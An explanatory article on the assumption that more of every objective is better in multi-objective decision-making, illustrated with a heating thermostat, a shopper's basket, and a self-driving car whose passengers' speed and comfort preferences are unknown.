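# The assumption that more of every objective is better: monotonic utility in multi-objective decision-making

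## What it means to prefer more of every objective

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices that involve several conflicting quantities, such as the price of a journey and the time it takes, or the effect of a drug and its side effects. Economists, engineers and computer scientists often suppose that the person who has to live with the outcome has a utility function, which turns all the quantities into a single number, and they look for the option with the highest number. They seldom know exactly what the function is, but they usually assume that it is monotonically increasing, which means that when one quantity goes up and none goes down, the number never falls.

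The assumption is that more of every objective is better, or at least no worse. People want less of some quantities, such as costs, but putting a minus sign in front of these makes them fit the assumption. Other quantities help for a while and then make no further difference, like spare umbrellas. These fit the looser version of the assumption, that more is no worse, but not the stricter version, that more is always better. The assumption fails for quantities that help up to a point and do harm beyond it, like salt in soup, and changing the sign doesn't fix this.

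### A warm room and a heating bill

Suppose a tenant controls the heating of her room and cares about how warm the room is in the evening and how much the heating costs. Each of these is an objective, meaning a quantity by which she judges an outcome. Because she wants a small bill, its score is negative, so an evening that costs €2 scores −2, which is higher and therefore better than the −3 for an evening that costs €3. Researchers also give costs a minus sign. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes commuters who choose between a taxi (cost 20, travel time 10) and a train (cost 5, travel time 30), and represents the two trips as (−20, −10) and (−5, −30).

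A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. The agent here is the thermostat, and "heat whenever the room is below 19 °C" is a policy. While the policy runs, each step brings a reward for each objective. Suppose that a step is one hour, that the reward for warmth is the number of degrees above 15 °C, and that the reward for money is minus the euros spent. The return is the total over a whole run, here an evening of four hours. If the room stays at 19 °C and the heating costs €0.50 an hour, the return is (16, −2). On a colder evening the same policy costs more, so the return varies from run to run. The expected return, again with one entry for each objective, is the policy's value vector. In symbols, much as Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, write them:

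$$\mathbf{G}^{\pi} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{R}_{t}, \qquad \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbf{R}_t$ is the vector of rewards at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. (An evening is short enough to leave the discounting out.)

The utility function, also known as a scalarising function, $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, maps a vector of $d$ objective values to one number. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. Suppose the tenant gives warmth a weight of 0.2 and money 0.8. Then (16, −2) is worth 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6. A policy that keeps the room at 21 °C for €0.90 an hour has the vector (24, −3.6) and is worth 1.92, so she turns the heating up. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the two policies are worth −0.2 and −0.84, so she leaves the thermostat alone. Under both sets of weights,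 she prefers more warmth and a smaller bill. Monotonicity assumes only this preference and doesn't specify the weights.

### The weak form and the strict form

A utility function is monotonically increasing in the weak sense if, for any two vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$,

$$(\forall i:\; x_i \ge y_i) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\mathbf{x}) \ge u(\mathbf{y}),$$

and it is strictly increasing if

$$(\forall i:\; x_i \ge y_i) \,\wedge\, (\exists j:\; x_j > y_j) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\mathbf{x}) > u(\mathbf{y}).$$

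The weak form of the assumption requires that an improvement never lowers utility, while the strict form requires that every improvement raises it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a function that gives every policy a score of zero. This function is weakly but not strictly increasing, so someone who is indifferent between all policies still satisfies the weak form.

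The condition to the left of the arrow in the strict form is called Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Suppose the tenant could also keep the room at 19 °C with the window ajar, for a vector of (16, −3). The vector (16, −2) dominates it because it gives the same warmth for a smaller bill. Neither (16, −2) nor (24, −3.6) dominates the other, because the first is cheaper and the second is warmer. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose value vectors are not dominated by any other policy's, so it includes the policies with these two vectors but not the open-window policy. If the tenant's utility function is strictly increasing, a designer can rule out the open window without knowing anything else about her.

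### With everything else equal, at every level of everything else

Monotonicity compares outcomes in which only one objective changes, so people often seem to violate it when they don't. Suppose a tenant turns down more heat because she can't afford it. Her refusal doesn't show that she dislikes warmth, because her bill would rise with the temperature. A proper test would ask whether she would refuse two more degrees at the same price.

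The condition must also hold at every level of the other objectives. If air movement is added as a third objective for the room, the tenant may welcome a stronger breeze at 28 °C but dislike it at 16 °C. Because the direction of her preference depends on the temperature, her utility function is not monotonic in air movement, and reversing the objective's sign does not make it so.

A simple formula can also violate monotonicity for some payoffs. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) gives one of its players the utility $p_1 \cdot p_2$, the product of two payoffs, and notes in a footnote that monotonicity holds only for positive payoffs. The restriction is needed because if the second payoff is −1, raising the first from 2 to 3 lowers the product from −2 to −3.

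Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, use $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and likewise note that it increases only where both values are zero or more. If the tenant's bill were entered as a negative number, this function would give a higher value to paying €3 (which squares to 9) than to paying €2 (which squares to 4), implying that she prefers the larger bill.

A subtler case is the Tchebycheff function, which Roijers and colleagues use as their example of a non-linear utility function. It measures a vector's distance from an optimistic reference point by adding the largest weighted gap on any one objective to a tiny multiple of the sum of all the weighted gaps. The score is the negative of that distance. The tiny addition makes the function strictly increasing up to the reference point, since otherwise only the objective with the largest weighted gap would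 count. With a reference point of (3, 3), weights of 0.5 and a multiple of 0.01, the vectors (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) score −1.015, −1.010 and −1.015. The score falls when the second objective goes from 3 to 4 because the function penalises values above the reference point as well as below it. The reference point therefore has to be optimistic enough that no policy can exceed it on any objective.

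### Averaging before or after

Because returns vary from run to run, somebody has to decide when to apply the utility function. Under scalarised expected returns (SER) the averaging comes first:

$$u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\right]\right)$$

SER suits a person who uses the same policy many times and cares about the average, such as a tenant who looks at her heating month by month. Rădulescu and colleagues report that most of the literature on planning and reinforcement learning (training software agents through rewards) uses SER.

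Under expected scalarised returns (ESR) each run gets its own utility, and the averaging comes afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\right)\right]$$

This suits someone who cares about the result of a single run, such as a patient who will go through a treatment once. The two criteria always agree if $u$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can pick different policies.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes et al., 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment to be effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two. Plan A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and plan B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A's expected value vector is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B's. Under SER, the patient prefers A, because its utility is 0.25 and B's is 0.2025. Under ESR, the patient prefers B, because A's utility is zero whichever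 outcome occurs.

A patient who picks the dominated plan does not violate monotonicity. Monotonicity applies to the vectors that go into the utility function, and under ESR those are actual outcomes, whereas (0.5, 0.5) is an average that no patient experiences. The result also does not depend on the product being flat at zero. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives a case in which the utility function is strictly increasing and the best policy under ESR is still dominated in expectation. This cannot happen under SER, because a strictly increasing function always gives the dominating value vector a higher utility.

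Mertens and colleagues also discuss a third option, in which the agent applies the utility function to the rewards at each step and then adds up the results. Their example is exposure to a toxic substance, where one large dose, a month's total and a long-run average can each do separate damage. Anyone who claims that "more is better" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the reward at a step, the total for one run, or the average over many runs.

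### Four shapes

With the other objectives fixed, utility can respond to a single objective in four basic ways. The numbers below are invented, and columns 0 to 4 represent increasing amounts of the objective.

| Shape | Example in the flat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Weakly increasing? | Strictly increasing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | money left after the bill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | yes | yes |
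| Falling | the bill itself, without its minus sign | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | no | no |
| Saturating | hot water in the tank | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| Single-peaked | room temperature | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | no | no |

Changing the sign of a falling objective turns it into a rising one. This does not work for the single-peaked row, because negating it gives 0, −2, −3, −2, 0, which falls and then rises. Single-peaked objectives are also called Goldilocks criteria, since both too little and too much are worse than the right amount.

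The saturating row fails the strict test because it goes completely flat. A curve that keeps flattening without ever becoming level passes, though this may make no practical difference. In Mertens and colleagues' toxicity example, each worker's daily dose is a negative reward, and utility follows an S-shaped curve. By their formula, cutting one worker's dose from 30 to 20 raises that worker's part of the utility from about 0.08 to 0.92. Cutting it from 10 to 0 adds less than 0.001, although the function is still strictly increasing. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (2024) deliberately models this kind of preference with utility functions that have a ceiling, because going from poor to acceptable can matter a lot while going from good to excellent adds little.

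The saturating row and the single-peaked row are identical up to column 2. Someone who has seen the tenant only in a cold or mild room cannot tell which row describes her, and could equally conclude that more warmth is always better. The weighted sums above are based on this assumption, which is reasonable at 19 and 21 °C but implies that she would still want more heat at 35 °C.

### How researchers state the premise

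Roijers and colleagues call strict monotonicity "quite a minimal constraint" and say it is hard to think of a utility function that violates it without "a highly unnatural notion of reward". Five years later, Rădulescu and colleagues call monotonicity "a rather minimal assumption to make" and paraphrase it as "we always want more of each objective". This paraphrase is stronger than their verbal definition, which requires only equal or higher utility. Even someone indifferent to every objective satisfies that weak form of monotonicity.

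Later papers repeat the premise in either its weak or its strict form. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) requires only the weak form. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (2021) describes its utility functions as "only assumed to be monotonically increasing" and explains that agents prefer more of an objective when the rewards for all the others are equal. Röpke and colleagues assume the strict form. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes these methods for aligning AI systems with the values of many different people, says that non-linear increasing functions represent stakeholders' true utility more accurately than weighted sums do. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs* calls weak monotonicity "a cornerstone of rational choice theory", and economists have their own arguments for it.

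The premise is minimal in that it doesn't fix the weights, the curvature, or how the objectives interact, beyond forbidding reversals. But it excludes every single-peaked preference, and such preferences are not unusual. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) states that utility functions in multi-objective problems "are monotonic in all objectives", yet one of its own motivating examples is a lake whose shore residents want the water level to stay within a certain range.

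The two passages are compatible only if the water level itself is not one of the objectives. The premise is false for these residents if the objective is "metres of water", but very probably true if it is "days within the range". The remark about unnatural rewards supports the same conclusion. If "reward" already means something people want more of, the premise is true almost by definition, and all the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure.

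The assumption that more of every objective is better is about preferences, not the environment. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), the rewards are part of the definition of the environment, and the utility function defines the outcome that somebody wants. For example, how much gas it takes to heat a room to 24 °C depends on the boiler and the walls. Two flatmates can agree on that amount and face the same policies with the same value vectors, but still disagree about whether 24 °C is better than 21 °C at the same price.

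## A shopper choosing a basket of goods

Consumer theory, the branch of economics that explains what people buy, starts from the same premise. A shopper chooses a bundle, a list of quantities such as three loaves of bread and two litres of milk, and economists usually assume that she would like more of each good. The goods are her objectives, and they needn't be groceries. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) allow a good to be any consideration a person has in mind, such as her partner's welfare.

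Nobody wants forty loaves of bread, but a defender of the premise that more is better has four replies. The shopper can throw away what she doesn't want. She will rarely have too much. If something does harm, its absence is a good. And a good that helps and then harms is often two goods treated as one. How well these replies work depends on how much of the premise needs defending, and economists usually state a stronger version than they need.

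### How much economists need

Osborne and Rubinstein call the strict form of the premise strong monotonicity. Under their looser condition, monotonicity, more of one good never makes the shopper worse off, and more of both makes her better off. A shopper with monotone preferences prefers (3, 7) to (2, 6), but she may be indifferent between (3, 7) and (3, 5). For example, someone buying left and right shoes may not care about extra right shoes, because a spare shoe is useless without its match.

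Local non-satiation is weaker. It requires only that, whatever bundle the shopper has, she would prefer some other bundle that is almost the same:

$$\forall \mathbf{x},\;\forall \varepsilon > 0,\;\exists \mathbf{y}:\quad \lVert \mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x} \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; u(\mathbf{y}) > u(\mathbf{x})$$

Monotone preferences over ordinary bundles are always locally non-satiated, since adding a crumb of bread and a drop of milk gives a better bundle nearby. But locally non-satiated preferences need not be monotone. A shopper who likes bread and dislikes packaging would always prefer a little more bread, so she is locally non-satiated, but more packaging makes her worse off.

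A bliss point is a bundle that the shopper likes at least as much as every other. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, she has an ideal bundle and prefers bundles that are closer to it. If her ideal is three loaves of bread and two litres of milk, and a bundle's score is minus its distance from the ideal, then five loaves and two litres score −2. Local non-satiation rules out bliss points because it means that a better bundle is always close by. But a shopper can lack a bliss point without being locally non-satiated. If she values only full boxes of eggs and full cartons of milk, she always wants another box, but when she has two and a half boxes, one more egg makes her no better off.

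In the table, $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to a whole number.

| Shopper | Utility | Weakly increasing? | Monotone? | Strongly monotone? | Locally non-satiated? | Bliss point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and milk, both always welcome | $x_1 + x_2$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Left and right shoes | $\min\{x_1, x_2\}$ | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bread and packaging | $x_1 - x_2$ | no | no | no | yes | no |
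| Full boxes and cartons only | $\lfloor x_1 \rfloor + \lfloor x_2 \rfloor$ | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ideal bundle (3, 2) | $-\lvert x_1 - 3 \rvert - \lvert x_2 - 2 \rvert$ | no | no | no | no | yes |

Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, get local non-satiation from two other assumptions. One is that no consumer has a bliss point. The other is that if she prefers bundle A to bundle B, she also prefers any mixture of A and B to B alone. A mixture that is 99.9% B lies right next to B, so there is always something better nearby. (The egg buyer breaks the second assumption.)

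Arrow and Debreu need this result because it makes the shopper spend her whole budget. If she had any money left over, she could afford every bundle close enough to the one she chose, and she would prefer one of those. This is a step in their proof that an economy can have prices at which demand does not exceed supply for any good. The step does not require that more of every good be better. For a second theorem, they assume only that there is at least one commodity of which every consumer always wants more. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare do assume that more of every good is better, but they add that this assumption is "not necessary for a theory of rational choice" and is there partly to simplify problems.

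A designer who wants to discard dominated options must assume more than local non-satiation. If the designer treats packaging as an objective to maximize, three loaves with two units of packaging dominate three loaves with one unit, but the shopper prefers the dominated bundle.

### Throwing the surplus away

Free disposal means that people can get rid of what they don't want at no cost. Border, in *Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model*, states it as a condition on production: if a plan $\mathbf{y}$ is possible, so is every plan that uses more inputs or delivers less output,

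$$\mathbf{y} \in Y \;\Rightarrow\; \{\mathbf{y}\} - \mathbb{R}^{\ell}_{+} \subset Y,$$

where $Y$ is the set of possible plans and $\ell$ is the number of commodities. The condition is about what people can do, and monotonicity is about what they want. Neither implies the other, since a shopper with a bin may still dislike eating a fourth loaf, and one who welcomes every loaf may have no bin.

Free disposal does make a difference to how she ranks the bundles she *receives*. If she can throw away any part of a bundle $\mathbf{x}$, its value to her is that of the best bundle she can keep:

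$$v(\mathbf{x}) = \max_{\mathbf{0} \le \mathbf{z} \le \mathbf{x}} u(\mathbf{z})$$

The function $v$ never falls when $\mathbf{x}$ grows, whatever the shape of $u$, because a shopper who receives more can still keep anything she could have kept before. For the shopper whose ideal is (3, 2), five loaves and two litres are worth −2 if she has to consume everything and 0 if she can throw away two loaves. Beyond her ideal, $v$ is flat, so disposal preserves the weak form of the premise but not the strict one. A designer can still discard dominated options without making the shopper worse off, although some discarded options may be just as good as those that remain.

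Bergstrom (1989), in *Free Disposal*, makes the same argument about prices. You might have to pay one person to take a good she dislikes, but its price in a competitive equilibrium can't be negative if someone who still wants other things finds it harmless, or if a firm can dispose of any amount of it without using inputs or making a mess. He also cites a Lewis Carroll scene in which a sheep offers Alice one egg for fivepence farthing or two for twopence, but she must eat both if she buys two. Alice buys one, in case they aren't nice. If she could have thrown away any egg she didn't want, she would have bought two and saved threepence farthing.

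Getting rid of surplus goods usually takes some money or effort. Suppose eating a surplus loaf lowers the shopper's utility by 1 and throwing it away lowers it by 0.4. She throws it away, but each loaf beyond the third still leaves her 0.4 worse off, so her utility peaks at three. The same is true if disposal lowers her utility by any amount, however small. Some surpluses can't be disposed of at all; a patient, for example, can't get rid of a pill she has already swallowed.

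Disposal that is free for the owner can also waste goods that other people want. *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics* offers a counterexample to Kenneth Arrow's claim that competitive markets remain efficient when consumers are satiable. For example, a man who has ten loaves and wants only three loses nothing by binning the other seven, but his neighbour might have eaten them.

Economic theory can do without the assumption of free disposal. Yamazaki, in *On a Problem of Proving the Existence of an Equilibrium*, shows that a very large economy can reach an equilibrium even if people can't discard goods and don't all desire them, provided that prices may be negative, so that people pay to have unwanted goods taken away. He also requires that if a good is desirable without limit, almost everybody regards it that way.

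An agent can't discard surplus return as easily as a shopper can discard surplus goods. Suppose a tenant wants her thermostat's return for warmth, counted in degrees above 15 °C each hour, to be 16, the total for four hours at 19 °C. If the room is at 21 °C for the first three hours, the total is already 18. Opening a window cools the next hour but doesn't reduce that total. If the reward can't go below zero, the agent can never get back to 16. If it can, an hour at 13 °C adds −2 and brings the total to 16, but the tenant has been too hot for three hours and too cold for one. So free disposal fails for the return unless the designer adds an action that cancels past reward and has no other effect.

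An agent that cannot discard reward may still be able to decline more of it, but this helps only if it can foresee when the next reward will take it past the best total. Suppose the best total is 5 and utility is minus the distance from 5. The agent has 4, and another step would add either 1 or 4 with equal probability. Stopping gives a utility of −1, while continuing gives 0 or −3, which averages −1.5, so an agent judged run by run should stop. With free disposal it should continue, because it could discard any excess and end with 5 either way.

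### Rarely having too much

Arrow and Debreu offer a version of their assumption that permits bliss points, as long as nobody can reach them. It applies only to the bundles that a consumer could obtain with existing technology and resources if she had complete control of the economy. Even with that control, she must still want more of something. This requirement is easy to satisfy because any good will do. For example, she may have too much bread but still want a larger palace.

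This gives much less support to the multi-objective premise, which makes a claim about every objective separately. If an objective has a peak, the premise holds for it only if no available policy can go past that peak, which a designer can check. If a tenant's favourite temperature is 22 °C and her boiler can't get the flat above 20 °C, more warmth is better for every policy the thermostat could follow. If her landlord installs a boiler that can heat the flat past 22 °C, the premise no longer holds, although her preferences haven't changed.

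Shoppers' purchases also seem to support the assumption more than they really do, because shoppers choose their own quantities. Someone whose utility from bread peaks at three loaves and then falls won't pay for a fourth, and neither will someone for whom a fourth makes no difference. The two buy the same amount at any positive price, so nobody can tell from their receipts which of them a free fourth loaf would harm. The difference shows up when someone else chooses the quantity, such as a generous host or an agent acting on the shopper's behalf.

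A shopper can also have enough of every good at once. Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, study markets in which some traders can afford their bliss points with money to spare, whatever the prices are. These traders leave part of their budgets unspent, so an ordinary equilibrium may not exist. To fix this, Dreze and Aumann share out the excess as dividends, making each trader's budget the market value of what she brought plus her dividend.

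More fundamentally, local non-satiation can't hold everywhere in a closed and bounded set of choices, because a continuous utility function always has a highest point on such a set. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, assume that the set of all the consumption and work a person could choose is closed and bounded, which seems reasonable given the finite number of hours in a day. Defenders of local non-satiation therefore have to argue that people run out of money before they reach the highest point.

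### Calling a harm by another name

The MIT notes deal with pollution by reversing its sign, so that the good becomes "less pollution". Arrow and Debreu similarly count hours of labour as negative consumption in a consumer's bundle, with a floor because nobody can work more than 24 hours a day. The minus sign on the tenant's heating bill works the same way.

Relabelling harmful items as goods can leave a shopper satiated. If every item on offer is harmful, her preferences are strongly monotone in the relabelled goods, yet the empty basket is her bliss point. The usual proof that monotone preferences are locally non-satiated doesn't apply there, because it requires that she can always add a little more. She can always add a crumb of bread to her basket, but she can't reduce pollution below zero.

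Relabelling also requires people to agree on the direction. *Consumption of Values* argues that shoppers who care about matters such as child labour or global warming will often have non-monotonic utility, when a purchase offends their values more than they enjoy it. If a vegetarian wants no meat and her flatmate wants more, no single sign for "grams of meat" suits them both. The vegetarian's preferences are also discontinuous at zero, because the difference between no meat and a trace of it matters to her in a way that one more trace doesn't. Changing the sign doesn't remove that jump, so even a tiny error in measuring meat could matter a great deal to her.

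### Splitting a peak in two

Relabelling does nothing for food, which is welcome up to a point and then unwelcome. Here the defender says that food isn't the real objective. A diner cares about nourishment and about comfort, and she wants more of both. With invented numbers:

| Portions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishment | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Comfort (minus discomfort) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
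| Sum | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The shopper's utility from portions peaks at two, but it rises with nourishment and with comfort. Replacing portions with these two objectives also helps a designer who knows nothing about her weights. If portions are the only objective, four portions dominate every other option. With nourishment and comfort as the objectives, one portion dominates zero and three dominate four, so the designer can recommend one, two or three.

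Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa half-jokingly make a split of this kind in the preface to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a standard work on decision analysis. They wanted its title to "promote justified sales but prevent unjustified ones". A conscientious author doesn't always want more sales, but does want more justified sales and fewer unjustified ones. A publisher's accounts record only the total, so anyone using the split would have to find out which buyers the book had disappointed.

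The main weakness of this defence is that a person has to know the parts and be able to measure them. The economist Jonsson argues, much like the defender, that goods aren't ends in themselves and that people's preferences for them derive from deeper ones. But he concludes that preferences for goods must always be incomplete, and that people buy some things just to find out whether they like them. If shoppers have to learn what they want from bread, an observer can't simply infer the parts from what they buy. The parts may also have peaks of their own, beyond which more is worse, as nourishment surely does when someone takes too many vitamins.

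Anyone free to choose the objectives can always make "more is better" true. If a quantity has a target, the objectives can be the negatives of the shortfall and the excess. More generally, any utility function $u$, however many peaks it has, can be made the only objective, and more of $u$ is better by definition. W. W. Norton's textbook slides *Preferences* (2010) use a milder version of this approach, defining a commodity as a "good" when people always prefer more of it. Under that definition, a shopper who refuses a fourth loaf hasn't violated monotonicity, because bread is then not a good. According to the MIT notes, however, economists assume non-satiation to reflect observed behaviour, and on that reading behaviour can count against the assumption.

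Local non-satiation predicts that people spend all their money, but it isn't easy to say which behaviour would contradict this. Arrow and Debreu's consumer spends her money over her whole economic life, and bread next year is a different commodity from bread today, so savings are not a counterexample. A counterexample would be money that she never spends and doesn't care to leave to anyone.

Monotonicity in each objective can be tested more sharply, provided we fix the objectives and how to measure them before looking at what the person chooses. It then predicts that, if she knows what she is getting, she will never pick a dominated option, so the diner won't take four portions. If she does, perhaps she is being polite to her host, and a defender of the premise can add politeness as a third objective. This is reasonable if politeness also explains her other choices, such as stopping at three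 when she eats alone. If it explains only this one dinner, adding it makes the premise impossible to refute.

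## A self-driving car whose passenger's preferences are unknown

A company that trains a self-driving car doesn't know who will ride in it. One passenger is late for a train and another has a bad back, so the company can't settle the trade-off between speed and comfort in advance. Hayes and colleagues divide such a case into three phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm computes a set of policies. In the selection phase, the passenger's preferences become known and she picks a policy from the set. In the execution phase, the car follows that policy.

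The passenger can only pick from the policies the algorithm has kept. If more of every objective is better, the algorithm can discard policies before anyone knows her utility function, which keeps the set small enough to choose from. If that assumption is false for her, the algorithm may discard the policy she would have liked best.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a passenger who is careful with money, in no hurry and prone to back pain. She gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. A company that knew these weights would need only one policy for her. At a speed bump, braking brings rewards of (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) for the three objectives, in that order, and accelerating brings (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted sum is 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car should brake.

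### Why a dominated policy is never the best

Suppose that a policy has the value vector $\mathbf{v}$ and that another available policy has a value vector $\mathbf{v}'$ that dominates it, written $\mathbf{v}' \succ_P \mathbf{v}$. For every strictly increasing $u$,

$$\mathbf{v}' \succ_P \mathbf{v} \;\Rightarrow\; u(\mathbf{v}') > u(\mathbf{v}),$$

so $\mathbf{v}$ does not have the highest utility. The proof uses nothing else about $u$, so the company can discard the dominated policy whoever turns up.

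If $u$ is only weakly increasing, the dominated policy may tie for best. Discarding it still does not leave the passenger worse off, as long as the company keeps a policy that dominates it. If the number of policies is finite, at least one policy that dominates it is itself undominated, because a chain of policies that each dominate the one before must end.

The argument holds even without a utility function. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) discusses lexicographic preferences, which rank the objectives and use a lower one only to break ties on those above it. A passenger might put safety first and consider speed only when two policies are equally safe. No utility function can represent such an order over all possible value vectors, but she would still never choose a dominated policy, because the dominating one is better on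 the highest-ranked objective where the two differ.

### A passenger with an ideal speed

Suppose the company has trained three policies and measured the average speed and comfort of each. A passenger likes comfort but feels uneasy when the car goes faster or slower than 50 km/h. Her utility is

$$u(\text{speed}, \text{comfort}) = \text{comfort} - 0.3\,\lvert \text{speed} - 50 \rvert.$$

| Policy | Speed (km/h) | Comfort | Her utility |
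|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 5 |

The company discards B because A dominates it, but the passenger would have chosen B. She picks C instead and loses one unit of utility. Nobody is likely to notice, because a passenger who wanted more of both speed and comfort, but cared mostly about comfort, would also pick C over A.

Negating speed makes matters worse, because C's vector becomes (−40, 8), which dominates both A and B and leaves the passenger no choice. Replacing speed with minus the distance from 50 km/h works, because B becomes (0, 6) and C becomes (−10, 8), and neither dominates the other. But the company would have to know her ideal speed during the learning phase, before it has learned anything about her.

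The company was right to discard B if the passenger's utility merely saturates with speed, so that she gains nothing above 50 km/h but doesn't mind going faster. With utility comfort + 0.3 · min(speed, 50), A scores 22, B 21 and C 20.

For a carsick passenger who dislikes speed at every level, the speed objective has the wrong sign. Suppose her utility is comfort − 0.1 · speed and there is a fourth policy with the vector (30, 7.5). C dominates this policy, but her utility is 4.5 for the policy and only 4 for C. Reversing the sign of speed would fix this for her, but the sign would then be wrong for the passenger who is late for her train.

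### What the company can discard if it assumes less

If the company assumes nothing about the passenger, it can't discard anything. Take any policy, with value vector $\mathbf{v}^*$, and consider the utility function

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = -\lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}^* \rVert.$$

This utility function is zero at $\mathbf{v}^*$ and negative everywhere else, so a passenger who has it likes the policy with value vector $\mathbf{v}^*$ best. Since $\mathbf{v}^*$ could be any vector, every policy is some possible passenger's favourite. The company can therefore drop a policy only if it keeps another with the same value vector.

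Giving up the assumption for speed alone is nearly as limiting. Suppose the company knows that passengers always prefer more comfort but knows nothing about how they feel about speed. It can then discard a policy only if another has exactly the same speed and more comfort. Otherwise, a passenger might insist on the discarded policy's speed, $s$, and have utility comfort − $M$ · |speed − $s$|, where $M$ is very large.

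Partial knowledge of passengers' preferences can help the company rule out some policies. If every passenger's utility has a single peak in speed, and the company knows that the peak is never below 50 km/h, it can treat higher speed as better when comparing policies at or below 50 km/h. It keeps all policies above that speed.

### From the undominated set to the convex hull

Researchers have several names for the set of policies that the algorithm returns, each based on a different assumption about $u$. Rodriguez-Soto defines the undominated set as all policies that are best for at least one utility function. If $u$ can be any function, this set contains every policy.

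The Pareto front consists of the policies that are best for at least one *strictly increasing* utility function. The dominance proof shows that any policy that is best for such a function must be on the front. To prove the converse, take a policy on the front with value vector $\mathbf{v}^*$, and give a bonus of 1 to every vector that is at least as high as $\mathbf{v}^*$ on every objective. Then add a strictly increasing term that always lies between 0 and 1. The total is strictly increasing, and $\mathbf{v}^*$ has the highest utility because it is the only available vector that gets the bonus. A company that assumes only strict monotonicity therefore can't safely remove policies from the front, except by keeping one policy for each value vector, which gives a Pareto coverage set.

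The convex hull contains the policies that are best for at least one weighted sum, and it is usually smaller than the front. Suppose the company adds a policy D with the vector (55, 7.2). Neither A nor C dominates D, but no positive weights make D the best. D matches or beats A only if a comfort point is worth at least 25 km/h, and it matches or beats C only if a comfort point is worth at most 18.75 km/h. A convex coverage set can be smaller still, because it needs only one best policy for each set of weights.

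| What the company assumes about $u$ | Which of A, B, C and D could be the best? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C, D |
| More comfort is better at the same speed | A, B, C, D |
| Strictly increasing in both | A, C, D |
| A weighted sum with positive weights | A, C |

The last row holds only if the weights are positive. Rodriguez-Soto's definition of the convex hull allows weights of any sign, so it also includes B. B is the best policy for a passenger who gives speed a weight of 0 and comfort a weight of −1, meaning that she wants the roughest ride possible.

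Whether the company needs D depends on whether the car may choose at random. If it follows A on three journeys out of four and C on the fourth, the average is (55, 7.25), which dominates D. Under SER, where only the average matters, the company therefore needs only A and C. Under ESR it also needs D, because a passenger whose utility is the smaller of (speed − 40)/20 and comfort − 7 gets 0 from every journey under A or C, but 0.2 from D.

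Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add that people often prefer policies without randomness for reasons of safety, accountability and interpretability. Their algorithm for finding the front of such policies relies heavily on monotonicity. It encloses all the possible value vectors in a box and looks for one policy at a time. When it finds one, it rules out every vector that the policy dominates, because nobody would want those. It also rules out every vector that is higher on all objectives, because the search would otherwise have found a better policy.

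This greatly reduces the number of searches. A box with ten steps along each of two objectives contains 100 cells, but by the paper's formula the algorithm needs at most 100 − 81 = 19 searches. With three objectives, it needs at most 271 searches for 1,000 cells. If passengers could have ideal speeds, the algorithm could not safely cross off the dominated vectors, because any cell might contain some passenger's favourite.

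### Judging each journey separately

Under ESR, the passenger cares about what happens on a single journey, so the company has to compare whole distributions of returns. The usual tool is first-order stochastic dominance. With one objective, policy $X$ dominates policy $Y$ if, for every threshold, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to end up at or below it. Everyone with an increasing utility function then finds $X$ at least as good. The same test for several objectives is

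$$F_X(\mathbf{v}) \le F_Y(\mathbf{v}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{v},$$

where $F_X(\mathbf{v})$ is the probability that $X$'s return is at or below $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective at once.

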